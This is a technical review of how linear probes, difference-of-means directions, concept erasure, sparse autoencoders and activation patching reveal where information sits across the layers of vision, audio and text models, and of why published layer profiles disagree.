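A researcher can also get a pattern without training a probe, by subtracting one group's average hidden state from the other's. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the two labels are equally common, this difference of means, $\Delta$, points in the same direction as the pattern. The best least-squares filter, $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, gives the direction from which a probe can read redness most accurately, while $\Delta$ gives the direction in which the hidden states move when redness changes.

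In the example with $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the two directions have very different properties:

| Direction, scaled to length 1 | Correlation with redness | Variance of the hidden states along it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| Pattern, $(1, 0)$ | 0.45 | 5 |

The filter is the better detector, but the hidden states barely vary along it, which matters when someone wants to remove the information about redness. Removing the filter's direction from every hidden state leaves both dimensions equal to $s/2 + n$, from which a new probe can still read redness with a correlation of 0.24. Removing the pattern's direction leaves $(0, n)$, which contains no information about redness.

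Fel and colleagues prove a general version of this. Removing the pattern's direction removes all linear information about the label at that layer. Removing the filter's direction disables one probe but leaves information that another probe can use, unless the two directions coincide.

They also compared directions in an image classifier that distinguished landbirds from waterbirds. Every waterbird in the training pictures had water behind it and every landbird had land, so it was impossible to tell from the labels whether the bird or the background mattered. The researchers estimated a direction for the background and penalised the classifier for relying on it. With the least-squares filter, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was only about 61–63%. The main experiments used the difference of means, and accuracy there was above 94% with the same image encoder kept frozen.

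A layer can retain information that no linear probe can detect. Fel and colleagues applied an erasure method called LEACE at layer 9 of the image model while the model continued to train. At that layer, a newly fitted linear probe for the background scored an AUROC of 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes could detect the background again within two layers.

LEACE had made the average hidden states for the two backgrounds equal, but their spreads still differed. A later layer can use this difference. Suppose a dimension is equally often +1 and −1 for red cars, and equally often +3 and −3 for other cars. Both groups average zero, so a logistic probe learns a weight of zero. But a feed-forward network can compute the absolute value and write it to the next layer as a linear signal. Training may have strengthened the leftover background signal in the bird classifier,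 so the recovery could be weaker in a frozen model.

The difference of means can also pick up the wrong property. In Janus-Pro, the average text vector had a length of 14 and the average image vector a length of 131, so the line between them lies within about 6 degrees of the image vector, whatever direction the text vector points in. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that this difference captured a gap in vector length rather than a clean contrast in meaning.

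### Probe weights and the features a model uses

Neither a filter nor a pattern shows which parts of a hidden state affect the model's answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed the model to respond incorrectly to factual statements, and it answered "True" or "False". Their probe was a direction that separates true statements from false ones at layer 20.

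They broke this direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Theirs had 16,384 features. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active, the probe's score is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w^\top d_i)$$

The researchers ranked the features by the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how closely each one aligns with the probe. They also ranked them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

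They then removed features and let the model finish its answer. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips didn't come from garbled output.

A further comparison averaged five runs, always removing 16 features:

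| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe's ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest in the model's ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Part of the shared features' advantage comes from how Tiwari and colleagues chose them, since one of the two rankings already measured influence on the answer. That can't explain all of the advantage, because the top features in that ranking flipped only 5.4% of answers. The advantage was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

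The top row of the table shows that the probe contained useful information about which features matter. Ranking by $w^\top d_i$ alone failed because it leaves out $f_i$, so a feature can rank high even if it is almost never active. Reading a filter without the covariance matrix is a similar mistake because it also leaves out how the hidden states vary.

Tiwari and colleagues also found that the penalty strongly affects which features get the largest weights. They trained logistic probes with four penalty settings, and all four reached at least 98% training accuracy. But only about four of the 30 features with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe were also in the top 30 of the most heavily penalised one.

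Nearly all of this evidence comes from one text-only model, one layer and one task. It's a good reason to distrust a list of a probe's top features, but we can't infer from it how large the mismatch would be in a multimodal model.

### What researchers can compare across layers

A fair comparison between layers needs a measure that doesn't change with the scale of the hidden states. One option is the standardised separation of the probe's scores on held-out photographs:

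$$D_\ell = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(v_1 + v_0)/2}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average scores of the red cars and the other cars at layer $\ell$, and $v_1$ and $v_0$ are the variances within each group. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies the numerator and denominator of $D_\ell$ by ten, so $D_\ell$ stays the same.

Suppose the two groups' average scores are 2 apart at layer 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, and 20 apart at layer 20, with a standard deviation of 10. The separation, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 4 at layer 10 but only 2 at layer 20. If the scores are bell-shaped, the best possible accuracy is about 98% at layer 10 and 84% at layer 20. Separation also helps to compare layers when every accuracy is close to 100%, because separations of 6 and 10 both give an accuracy above 99.8%.

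Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a related measure that doesn't need a trained probe, the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. It is the distance between two group averages relative to the noise in each direction, calculated using separate parts of the data so that random error doesn't inflate the result. Estimating the noise in thousands of dimensions takes many examples, so the separation of the probe's scores is more practical with a few hundred photographs.

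Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016), in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, warn that differences in decoding performance are meaningful only if the noise level is the same. This is less of a problem within one frozen model, where the same photographs pass through every layer and there is no measurement noise. The problem returns when one probe reads the average of several hundred image tokens and another reads a single token, because averaging reduces noise.

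Researchers can check whether the colour keeps the same direction from layer to layer by taking the cosine between the difference-of-means directions of successive layers. The directions are comparable because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so dimension 7 is the same coordinate before and after the layer. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

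Noise in the estimated directions lowers the cosine even if the true direction doesn't change. To correct for this, split the photographs into halves $A$ and $B$ and calculate the direction from each half. If $r_\ell$ is the cosine between the two halves at layer $\ell$, then

$$\frac{\cos\left(\Delta_\ell^{A},\, \Delta_{\ell+1}^{B}\right)}{\sqrt{r_\ell \, r_{\ell+1}}}$$

estimates the cosine between the layers without the sampling noise. If the halves agree at 0.80 in both layers and the cosine between layers is 0.76, the corrected value is 0.95, so the direction hardly changed. The two layers should use different halves because the same photographs cause similar errors at neighbouring layers.

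Close agreement between the directions from two halves of the data shows that there are enough examples, but a different kind of image could still give a different direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found split-half cosines of at least 0.9992 for the text–image directions in their main tests. When they replaced random pixels with photographs, the cosine between the old and new directions was only 0.29 to 0.60 in the early layers of Qwen3-VL, where the average text and image vectors lie close together. It was at least 0.98 in the layers that mattered most in their tests of that model.

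Another option is to train a probe at one layer and test it at another. Grootswagers and colleagues describe the equivalent in brain research, temporal generalisation, in which researchers train a classifier on brain activity at one moment and test it at others. For a 32-layer model, this gives a 33 by 33 grid of scores. A block of high scores suggests that those layers hold the colour in the same form, as they would if layer 5 wrote it and later layers left it unchanged.

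Each layer needs its own centring and scaling before the test, so that a constant shift doesn't make the probe fail. Even then, a probe can fail to transfer when the colour hasn't changed direction. Suppose a later layer sets $x_2$ to a constant and leaves $x_1 = s + n$ unchanged. The difference of means is still $(1, 0)$, but the old filter $(1, -1)$ can no longer cancel the brightness, and its correlation with redness drops from 1 to 0.45. If a probe fails to transfer but the difference of means keeps its direction, a change in the noise is the more likely explanation.

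## What probes have found in vision and audio models

Published layer profiles for multimodal models peak anywhere from the first decoder layer to the last. Much of this variation comes from differences in measurement rather than in the models, because researchers have looked for different facts, at different tokens, and with different readouts.

### Matching a caption to a picture

*Probing Multimodal Large Language Models for Global and Local Semantic Representations* (Tao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for the middle layers. The researchers gave four models a photograph and a caption, asked whether the caption was right, and trained a linear probe on the last token to predict the correct answer. Half of the captions belonged to other photographs. To make these hard to spot, the researchers drew 5,000 of them for each true caption and kept the most similar.

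Probe accuracy was highest at layer 9 of 24 in Kosmos-2, layer 20 of 40 in Emu, layer 18 of 32 in Qwen-VL and layer 23 of 32 in LaVIT. In all four models, it fell towards the final layers.

Tao and colleagues suggest that hidden states in the top layers mostly represent the next word and carry less information about the picture and caption as a whole. They tested this on object recognition with two prompts. One listed every type of object in the photograph except one, so that the missing object was the natural next word, and the other listed no objects. Listing the other objects made the missing one easier to read from the upper layers and harder to read from the lowest ones. In Kosmos-2, the recognition score rose until the second-to-last layer.

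This explanation doesn't fully account for the caption prompt, which ended with "Is it right? Answer:". The next word should have been yes or no, which is also what the probe had to predict, so the answer should have become easier to read near the top layers. Tao and colleagues point out that models without task-specific fine-tuning often answer such questions badly, so the drop may be peculiar to models of that period. When Kawasaki and colleagues asked newer models yes/no questions about images, probes on the last token ended up more accurate than probes on the image or question tokens.

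### What the image tokens carry

A last-token probe can't show what happens at the image tokens. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined those tokens in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which has 28 decoder layers. They read value vectors instead of hidden states. Leaving out normalisation, a value vector is

$$v_i^{\ell} = W_V^{\ell}\, h_i^{\ell-1}$$

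where $W_V^{\ell}$ is a learned matrix that turns the hidden state into a shorter vector. Attention copies values to later positions and never the hidden state itself, so the values contain only what a layer can pass on. A fact can disappear from them and still be present in the residual stream.

Some tasks involved segmentation, picking out the image tokens that cover an object. Others involved correspondence, matching a point on one object, such as a cat's left ear, to the same point in another picture or video frame. Averaged over tasks, segmentation performance peaked at layers 14 and 15 and then fell steeply. Correspondence performance was flat at first, rose sharply between layers 7 and 10, and fell sharply by layer 13.

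In the individual tasks, segmentation scores peak slightly later, at around layer 17 or 18, and follow two patterns across the layers. In two of the tasks, the readout was a classifier trained on five labelled pictures or a clustering method. Scores on these were high in the earliest layers, dipped, and recovered around layer 17. In the other two, the readout compared each image value with the vector for a word or phrase, and scores climbed steadily. A likely explanation is that an object's outline is readable from the start, but image vectors take about 17 layers to match word vectors.

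The decoder added less to segmentation than to correspondence. The best value vector beat the connector's output by 2.0 to 5.2 points on the segmentation tasks and by 8.4 to 9.2 points on correspondence. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues compared the best of 112 value vectors (four in each layer) with a single vector from the connector.

For some kinds of information, probe accuracy has no clear peak across layers. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) averaged the hidden states of all the image tokens in LLaVA-Next-7B and trained linear probes to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The probes did well throughout the model, about as well as classifiers trained on the output of good image encoders. Presumably, the model's image encoder had already made the class readable before layer 0.

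Rajaram and colleagues found that the share of features with the same meaning in images and text rose with depth. They trained sparse autoencoders at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, then showed people the image patches and words that activated each of at most 25 features per layer. Because the samples were small, the general trend is more reliable than any difference between neighbouring layers. An image's class can evidently be about as readable at layer 8 as at layer 24, even though the two modalities share fewer features at layer 8.

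*Beyond the Vocabulary* compares three models without training a probe. The researchers used independent component analysis, which needs no labels, to find axes where the tokens' scores on one axis are as statistically independent as possible of their scores on the others. They fitted 740 axes per layer to the image tokens of 740 photographs and examined the 100 highest-scoring tokens on each axis. They counted an axis as object-selective if most of those tokens covered the same kind of object.

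Object-selective axes were common in the shallow layers of Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and less common in the intermediate layers. Their share rose again in the deeper layers of LLaVA and Gemma but stayed low in Qwen. The share of axes for a token's position in the picture grew much larger in Qwen's deep layers but stayed low and fairly steady in the other two models.

When the number of object axes drops, the layer's information about objects may still be there but spread over several axes, which a linear probe could combine. The counting rule could also include an axis that responds to only one photograph. LLaVA turns every photograph into 576 tokens, so a single close-up of a zebra could supply all 100 of an axis's top tokens, and that axis would count as an axis for zebras. Requiring the top tokens to come from several photographs would fix this. The researchers found similar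 trends with 74 and 265 axes, but they checked this only on Qwen.

### Voices, emotions and speech sounds

Audio models that have an encoder seem at first to follow a simple order. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, averaged the hidden states of the audio tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, which both have 28 decoder layers. Linear probes for the speaker's age, gender and emotion did best in the first seven layers, dropped at the eighth and ended near chance. (Yang and colleagues number these seven layers 0 to 6, because they count the first layer's output as 0.)

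Probes for the speaker's intent, such as switching on the bathroom light, showed almost the reverse pattern. Accuracy was low in the first seven layers, jumped at the eighth and fell after the fifteenth. The test commands were worded differently from the training commands, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a phrase alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that training on the content of speech leads these models to suppress information about how it sounds.

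But Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, got a very different result with the same model, Qwen2.5-Omni. They used recordings of the same sentences spoken in seven styles, including happy, sad, whispering and laughing, and tested each probe on a speaker who was not in its training data. Accuracy was about 84% late in the audio encoder, 81% after the connector and still 74% at the last decoder layer, compared with 14% by chance.

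Both studies averaged the audio tokens and used linear probes, so neither choice explains the gap. The labels might explain it, since whispering and laughing change the sound drastically, and probes could still detect them where they can't detect a sad tone. This doesn't easily explain the gender result, though, because gender is also obvious from the sound.

The difference may also come from how the probes were fitted. Yang and colleagues used only 100 recordings per class, which is few for vectors with thousands of dimensions. Koduru and colleagues standardised every dimension and penalised large weights. If Yang and colleagues fitted their probes to raw hidden states, a few dimensions with very large values could have masked a weaker signal in the later layers. Running both sets of labels through the same pipeline would show whether the fitting explains the difference. Until then, it isn't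 safe to conclude that Qwen2.5-Omni discards information about emotion halfway through its decoder.

Koduru and colleagues found different patterns in the other decoders they probed. In Qwen2-Audio, accuracy stayed at 78–80% throughout. In Chroma-4B, it fell from 85% in the encoder to 58% on entry to the language backbone, rose to 80% about 12 layers later and ended at 60%. Later layers can't recover information that never reached them, so unless the style came in through some other input, it must have been present at the 58% point in a form that the averaged linear probe missed.

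In all of these models, a high probe score in the early decoder layers may just reflect information the encoder had already extracted. Gemma 4 12B avoids this problem because it has no encoder. Rahul and colleagues found that a linear probe couldn't predict the pitch of a voice at layer 0 of this model, where its $R^2$ was −0.02, but its $R^2$ had risen to 0.93 by layer 4. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

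Loudness peaked at layer 5, the speaker's identity at layer 6, gender at layer 8 and regional dialect at layer 10. Speech sounds and the beginnings of words both peaked at layer 11. Several have broad, overlapping plateaus, so the order is only approximate.

Later layers lost some of this information. The score for speech sounds (macro-F1, which gives every sound equal weight) fell from 0.65 at layer 11 to 0.13 at layer 24. Accuracy at naming the speaker fell from 99.7% to 0.4% at the last layer, where the score for gender was 0.998. These last two results are consistent, because the recordings come from 462 speakers. A probe that could read only gender, and guessed the same man for every male voice and the same woman for every female voice, would be right 2 times in 462, or 0.4%.

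Harwath and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned version of the same model with a form of canonical correlation analysis. This method finds the directions in the hidden states that correlate best with a set of labels, then averages the correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the hidden state. Similarity to the sound's frequency spectrum peaked at layer 3, to speech sounds at layer 8 and to words at layer 9. Similarity to the meaning of the whole sentence began to grow at layer 10 and stayed high through the last layer. In Inkling-Small, a 42-layer model that also has no encoder, similarity peaked at layer 7 for speech sounds and layer 9 for words.

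This order roughly matches what earlier researchers found in dedicated speech encoders, which supports the view that Gemma's early layers act as an encoder. Harwath and colleagues also tested this view by processing the image, the sound and the question separately up to a chosen layer before combining them. Accuracy on questions that require both image and sound held steady when they combined the inputs at any layer up to about 12, and fell when they combined them at later layers.

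The built-in encoder is weaker than a separate one for some tasks. Of Gemma's first 12 layers, layer 10 gave the best overall results on a set of image tasks, but it scored only 54% at identifying pet breeds, compared with 93% for the image encoder SigLIP2. Harwath and colleagues tested only those 12 layers, so a later one might do better.

### Splitting the information into four parts

Each of these profiles follows one kind of label at one set of tokens. Wu and colleagues compared two sets of tokens at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. Their method, partial information decomposition, gets the four parts introduced earlier ($R$, $U_V$, $U_L$ and $S$) from three quantities:

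$$I(X_V; Y) = R + U_V$$
$$I(X_L; Y) = R + U_L$$
$$I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the averaged hidden states $X_V$ or $X_L$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $Y$. There are three equations and four unknowns, so the researcher has to choose a rule for the shared part, $R$. Wu and colleagues give this one:

$$R = \min\{I(X_V; Y),\; I(X_L; Y)\}$$

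Suppose the image positions provide 0.3 bits about a yes/no answer, the question positions provide 0.8, and the two together provide 0.9. Then $R = 0.3$, the vision-only part $U_V$ is 0, the language-only part $U_L$ is 0.5, and the joint part $S$ is 0.1.

In LLaVA-1.5, the vision-only part was largest at layer 0 or 1 and shrank with depth. The language-only part dipped around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. Wu and colleagues list these turning points twice for the same model, and the two lists differ by up to three layers, so the layer numbers are approximate. LLaVA-1.6 showed almost the same pattern, but the two models have the same image encoder and the same number of decoder layers, so their agreement is weak evidence about other designs.

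The vision-only part can shrink without the image positions losing information. If the question positions come to encode the car's colour, the colour moves from $U_V$ to $R$ even if nothing changes at the image positions. The result is therefore compatible with ImageNet probes working well at every depth.

The sizes of the four parts are hard to trust. Under the published rule, $R$ equals one of the first two quantities, so either $U_V$ or $U_L$ has to be zero. But in the table of final-layer results for LLaVA-1.5, both are above zero in five of the six tasks. An older version of the rule, which takes the minimum separately for each possible answer, allows both to be above zero, but Wu and colleagues print a different formula.

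The totals are also implausibly large, averaging 22.28 bits at the final layer. A yes/no answer contains at most 1 bit, and a choice among 1,000 answers at most about 10. Wu and colleagues sometimes define $Y$ as the model's numerical score for the correct answer, which could contain more. But if that score follows a bell curve, 22.28 bits would mean predicting it to within about a five-millionth of its spread from roughly 900 examples per task. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values.

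Wu and colleagues are inconsistent even about the relative size of the joint part. Their abstract puts it below 2%, but their averages give 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%, and it is above 2% in every task.

The estimates also depend on dimension reduction. Nine hundred examples are too few to estimate mutual information reliably from vectors of 4,096 numbers, so Wu and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. They kept enough directions to cover 95% of the variance. This step can discard most of the information about a label, because that information may lie in a direction with little variance.

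In the earlier example of redness and brightness, with $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, a probe can read redness perfectly from $x_1 - x_2$. The first principal component points roughly along $(0.75, 0.66)$ and explains 95% of the variance, but its correlation with redness is only 0.26. Keeping only this component therefore discards nearly all the information about the car.

Wu and colleagues repeated their analysis with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions, which covered about 90% to 98% of the variance. The turning points and the ordering of the parts at the final layer stayed the same, so the choice among those three settings matters little. All three settings discard the low-variance directions, so this check can't rule out information there.

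### Why the profiles disagree

| Study | Model (decoder layers) | Label | Tokens and readout | Strongest at layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | Kosmos-2 (24) | Caption matches picture | Last token, linear probe | 9 | 0.38 |
| Tao and colleagues | Emu (40), Qwen-VL (32), LaVIT (32) | Caption matches picture | Last token, linear probe | 20, 18, 23 | 0.50, 0.56, 0.72 |
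| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (28) | Segmentation | Image value vectors, several readouts | 14–15 on average, 17–18 in single tasks | 0.50–0.64 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B (28) | Correspondence | Image value vectors, nearest neighbour | About 10 | 0.36 |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-Next-7B (32) | ImageNet class | Average image token, linear probe | High throughout | – |
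| *Beyond the Vocabulary* | Qwen3-VL-8B (36), LLaVA-1.5-7B (32), Gemma-3-4B (34) | Share of object axes | Image tokens, component analysis | Shallow layers, and again deep in LLaVA and Gemma | Varies |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio (28 each) | Age, gender, emotion | Average audio token, linear probe | 1–7 | 0.04–0.25 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio (28 each) | Intent | Average audio token, linear probe | 8–15 | 0.29–0.54 |
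| Koduru and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | Speaking style | Average audio token, linear probe | Start of decoder, then a slow decline | 0 |
| Rahul and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B (48) | Pitch, speaker, speech sounds | Audio tokens (averaged for speaker), linear probe | 4, 6, 11 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.23 |
| Harwath and colleagues | Gemma 4 12B (48) | Speech sounds | Audio tokens, canonical correlation | 8 | 0.17 |
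| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32) | Vision-only information about the answer | Average image and question tokens, information estimate | 0–1 | 0–0.03 |

Even within one model, the layer where probe performance peaks depends heavily on the label being predicted. In LLaVA-OneVision, probes on the same image tokens peak several layers earlier for correspondence than for segmentation. Tao and colleagues found a bigger gap in Kosmos-2, where last-token probes peaked at layer 9 for caption matching and near the top for object recognition.

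The choice of model can matter just as much. Tao and colleagues used the same label, token and probe in four models, and the peak still ranged from 0.38 to 0.72 of the way up the layers. Like Yu and Lee's three models, these four differ in too many ways to tell which difference is responsible. The same is true of the three models in *Beyond the Vocabulary*. For example, Gemma-3 lets an image's tokens attend to each other in both directions, and Qwen3-VL varies the number of tokens with the size of the image.

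A probe can miss an effect entirely if it reads the wrong token positions. In Inkling-Small, Harwath and colleagues found that the hidden states at the image and audio tokens hardly depended on the other inputs through most of the model's layers, but those at the boundary tokens between the inputs changed sharply after layer 12. A researcher who probed only the image and audio tokens could easily conclude that the model never combines its inputs.

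The choice of readout can shift a peak by a few layers. For speech sounds in Gemma 4 12B, Harwath and colleagues found the peak at layer 8, and Rahul and colleagues found it at layer 11. The two teams also used different recordings and versions of the model. The gap is small, since the linear probe had already reached 95% of its best score at layer 8.

A decoder layer's relative depth depends on whether encoder layers are counted. Qwen2.5-Omni has 32 encoder layers below its 28 decoder layers, so its first seven decoder layers are layers 33 to 39 of 60. Age, gender and emotion are most readable in those seven layers, which are at a relative depth of 0.04 to 0.25 in the decoder alone but 0.55 to 0.65 when the encoder is included. Gemma has no encoder layers before its decoder, so its peak for speech sounds stays at 0.23. The combined count is crude because encoder layers are usually smaller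 than decoder layers, but it is fairer than comparing the two decoders directly.

### Is it in the middle layers?

If "the middle" means the middle third of the decoder, this summary fits caption matching in three of Tao and colleagues' four models, segmentation in LLaVA-OneVision, and most of the layer range for spoken intent. It barely fits correspondence. Palacios and colleagues found that training layers 7 to 17 was nearly enough when fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5. This also points to the middle, but it concerns where training helps, not where a fact is readable.

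The summary does not hold for the other cases. ImageNet classes are readable throughout LLaVA-Next. Properties of the voice are either easiest to read near the start of the decoder or stay readable through to the last layer. The missing object in Tao and colleagues' prompts is easiest to read near the last layer, where the model is about to output it as the next word.

A better rule of thumb is that properties of the raw signal appear in early layers, labels that require meaning or a comparison between inputs appear in middle layers, and the next word appears in late layers. This rule holds only for decoders that sit on top of an encoder. In Gemma 4 12B, word identity peaks at layer 9 of 48. Probing only the middle third of that model, layers 16 to 32, would miss every peak that Rahul and colleagues found.

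## Why the most readable layer may not compute or use the information

A peak in a layer profile marks the depth where one kind of probe does best. The layer that wrote the information may be much lower in the stack, and the model may use the information at a different layer or not at all.

### Information written once stays readable

Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless another layer deletes it, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They mostly studied tiny models with no feed-forward networks, but layers in LLaVA or Gemma add to the residual stream in the same way.

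A small example shows how far the peak can drift from the layer that did the work. Suppose layer 8 writes the car's colour along one direction of the last token's hidden state, as +1 for red cars and −1 for all others. The stream already varies along that direction for an unrelated reason, say the brightness of the photograph. If this noise is bell-shaped with standard deviation $\sigma$, and half the cars are red, the best probe answers "red" whenever the value is positive. Its accuracy is

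$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. With $\sigma = 1$, the probe at layer 8 scores 84%.

Layers 9 to 20 subtract half of the brightness without writing anything about the colour. This cuts $\sigma$ to 0.5 and raises the accuracy to 98%. Layers 21 to 30 then prepare the next word and add other material along the same direction.

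| After layer | Colour signal | Noise ($\sigma$) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | ±1 | 1 | 84% |
| 20 | ±1 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 30 | ±1 | 1.5 | 75% |

The profile peaks at layer 20, although layer 8 wrote the colour and the signal never changed size afterwards.

The example works only if layers 9 to 20 get the brightness from somewhere the probe can't. If another direction of the same hidden state held a clean copy of the brightness, the probe at layer 8 would subtract it too and score 100%. The later layers could instead use attention to copy the brightness from the image tokens, or a feed-forward network to compute it nonlinearly.

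Elhage and colleagues saw hints that real models clean up in this way. Some feed-forward neurons write almost the opposite of what they read, and some attention heads seem to do the same for the current token. A residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the neurons and heads that write to it, so clearing out old information would make sense. How much this contributes to a typical layer profile is an open question.

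### What depth can add

A rising profile can give the impression that the model knows more about the picture with every layer. For the sequence as a whole, that is impossible. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) states the rule, known as the data-processing inequality: computing on data can't increase its mutual information with anything else. A decoder layer computes its output from the hidden states below it. If $H^\ell$ stands for the hidden states at all positions after layer $\ell$, and $Y$ for the car's colour, then

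$$I(H^{\ell+1}; Y) \le I(H^{\ell}; Y)$$

Ten equally likely colours amount to 3.3 bits. If the image tokens contain all 3.3 bits at layer 0, no later layer can contain more, and if the encoder lost the colour, no decoder layer can bring it back. (In Llama-3.2-Vision, image content enters partway up, so $H^\ell$ has to include the encoder's output.)

A single position can gain information, because attention draws on the positions before it:

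$$I(h_i^{\ell+1}; Y) \le I(h_1^{\ell}, \ldots, h_i^{\ell}; Y)$$

The right-hand side covers every position up to $i$, so the last prompt token starts with 0 bits about the picture and can end with all 3.3. An average over the image tokens can also gain information, because averaging discards much of what the separate tokens contain.

When accuracy rises at some position, either the information arrived there or it was already there and became easier to read. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* compares the second case to decrypting a message. The encrypted text contains everything the plain text does, but a reader can do much more with the plain text. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) similarly argues that BERT's hidden states contain exactly the information in the original sentence and are useful because they make it more accessible.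 Both papers replace mutual information with measures that can increase with processing, which better matches how probe scores behave.

A simple encoding can hide information from a linear probe. Suppose two dimensions of a hidden state are each +1 or −1, and the car is red when their signs match. A linear probe scores 50%. A feed-forward network can multiply the two numbers and write the product into a third dimension, after which a linear probe scores 100%. That layer computed the colour in a useful sense, even though the information was already present. The accuracy curve can look the same in the brightness example, where the later layers contribute nothing about the colour.

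A falling probe curve is just as ambiguous. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard decoder-only model, two different text prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token, even after training. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm also reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer, working from left to right and trying vocabulary items at each position until one reproduces the observed state.

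So a text fact that a probe can read at layer 10 but not at layer 40 has usually changed form rather than disappeared. The proof covers prompts made of discrete tokens, but not the continuous vectors an encoder makes from a photograph. It also doesn't show how hard the fact is to extract, since two hidden states can differ by an amount too small for any later layer to use.

### Readable in one place, influential in another

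Researchers often use activation patching to test whether a hidden state affects the output. They run the model on two inputs and copy a hidden state from the first run into the second, at the same layer and position. If the second run's answer moves towards the first run's answer, something in the copied state affects the answer.

A language model predicts its next word from the state at the last position of the last layer. Copying that state into another run therefore always carries over the whole answer, and copying an image token's state at the last layer never has any effect, however well a probe can read it. Because these results are fixed in advance, only the shape of the curve between the first and last layers is informative.

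Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching in a 12-layer vision transformer that they had fine-tuned to count black squares and rectangles. The model counts up to ten objects with 100% accuracy. It has one token for each image patch and a CLS token that collects information for the final prediction. Huang and Chang paired an image of two objects with a copy missing one object, and patched one token at a time. They also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

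| Token | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Object | Final | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Yes, over 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Yes | Yes |

The pattern generally held across 20 pairs of images. A probe on the object tokens would point to the final layers, where those tokens have no effect.

The middle-layer result is strange because the patched object appeared in both images and looked the same in both, yet copying its state changed the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. Its token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image. That information seems unlikely to be the exact count, because in a harder pair, with three objects in one image and one in the other, patching the shared rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A less specific fact, such as "there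 is another object", would fit both results. The probe may have done badly because it was trained to predict the wrong label.

The CLS result also needs careful interpretation. After CLS is patched in a middle layer, attention keeps adding information from the object tokens, which still belong to the other image, and this information could outweigh the copied count. Huang and Chang offer a similar explanation, which they call preliminary.

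In a text model, the gap between the two depths can be much wider. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, had Llama-3.3-70B write 28 conversations in which two characters plan a research project. The characters ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never mentioned their credentials. Just before a character's next turn, probes on every fourth of the model's 80 layers predicted the other character's expertise. Accuracy peaked at 79% at layer 8 and was near chance by layer 40.

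A follow-up experiment used pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's expertise and added the difference between their hidden states at a single layer. A probe at the last layer measured how much of that difference reached it, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The score was 0.01 when the difference was added at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and over 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no comparable rise.

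This result is weaker than it sounds because of how the effect was measured. Adding the difference at the layer where the probe reads it gives an effect of about 1 by design, so the curve had to rise somewhere. The last-layer probe is also meant to detect expertise, but such probes score near chance at that depth, so it may be responding to other differences between the conversations. In a direct comparison of the final hidden states, without a probe, the change began to grow at layer 8 and levelled off by layer 32.

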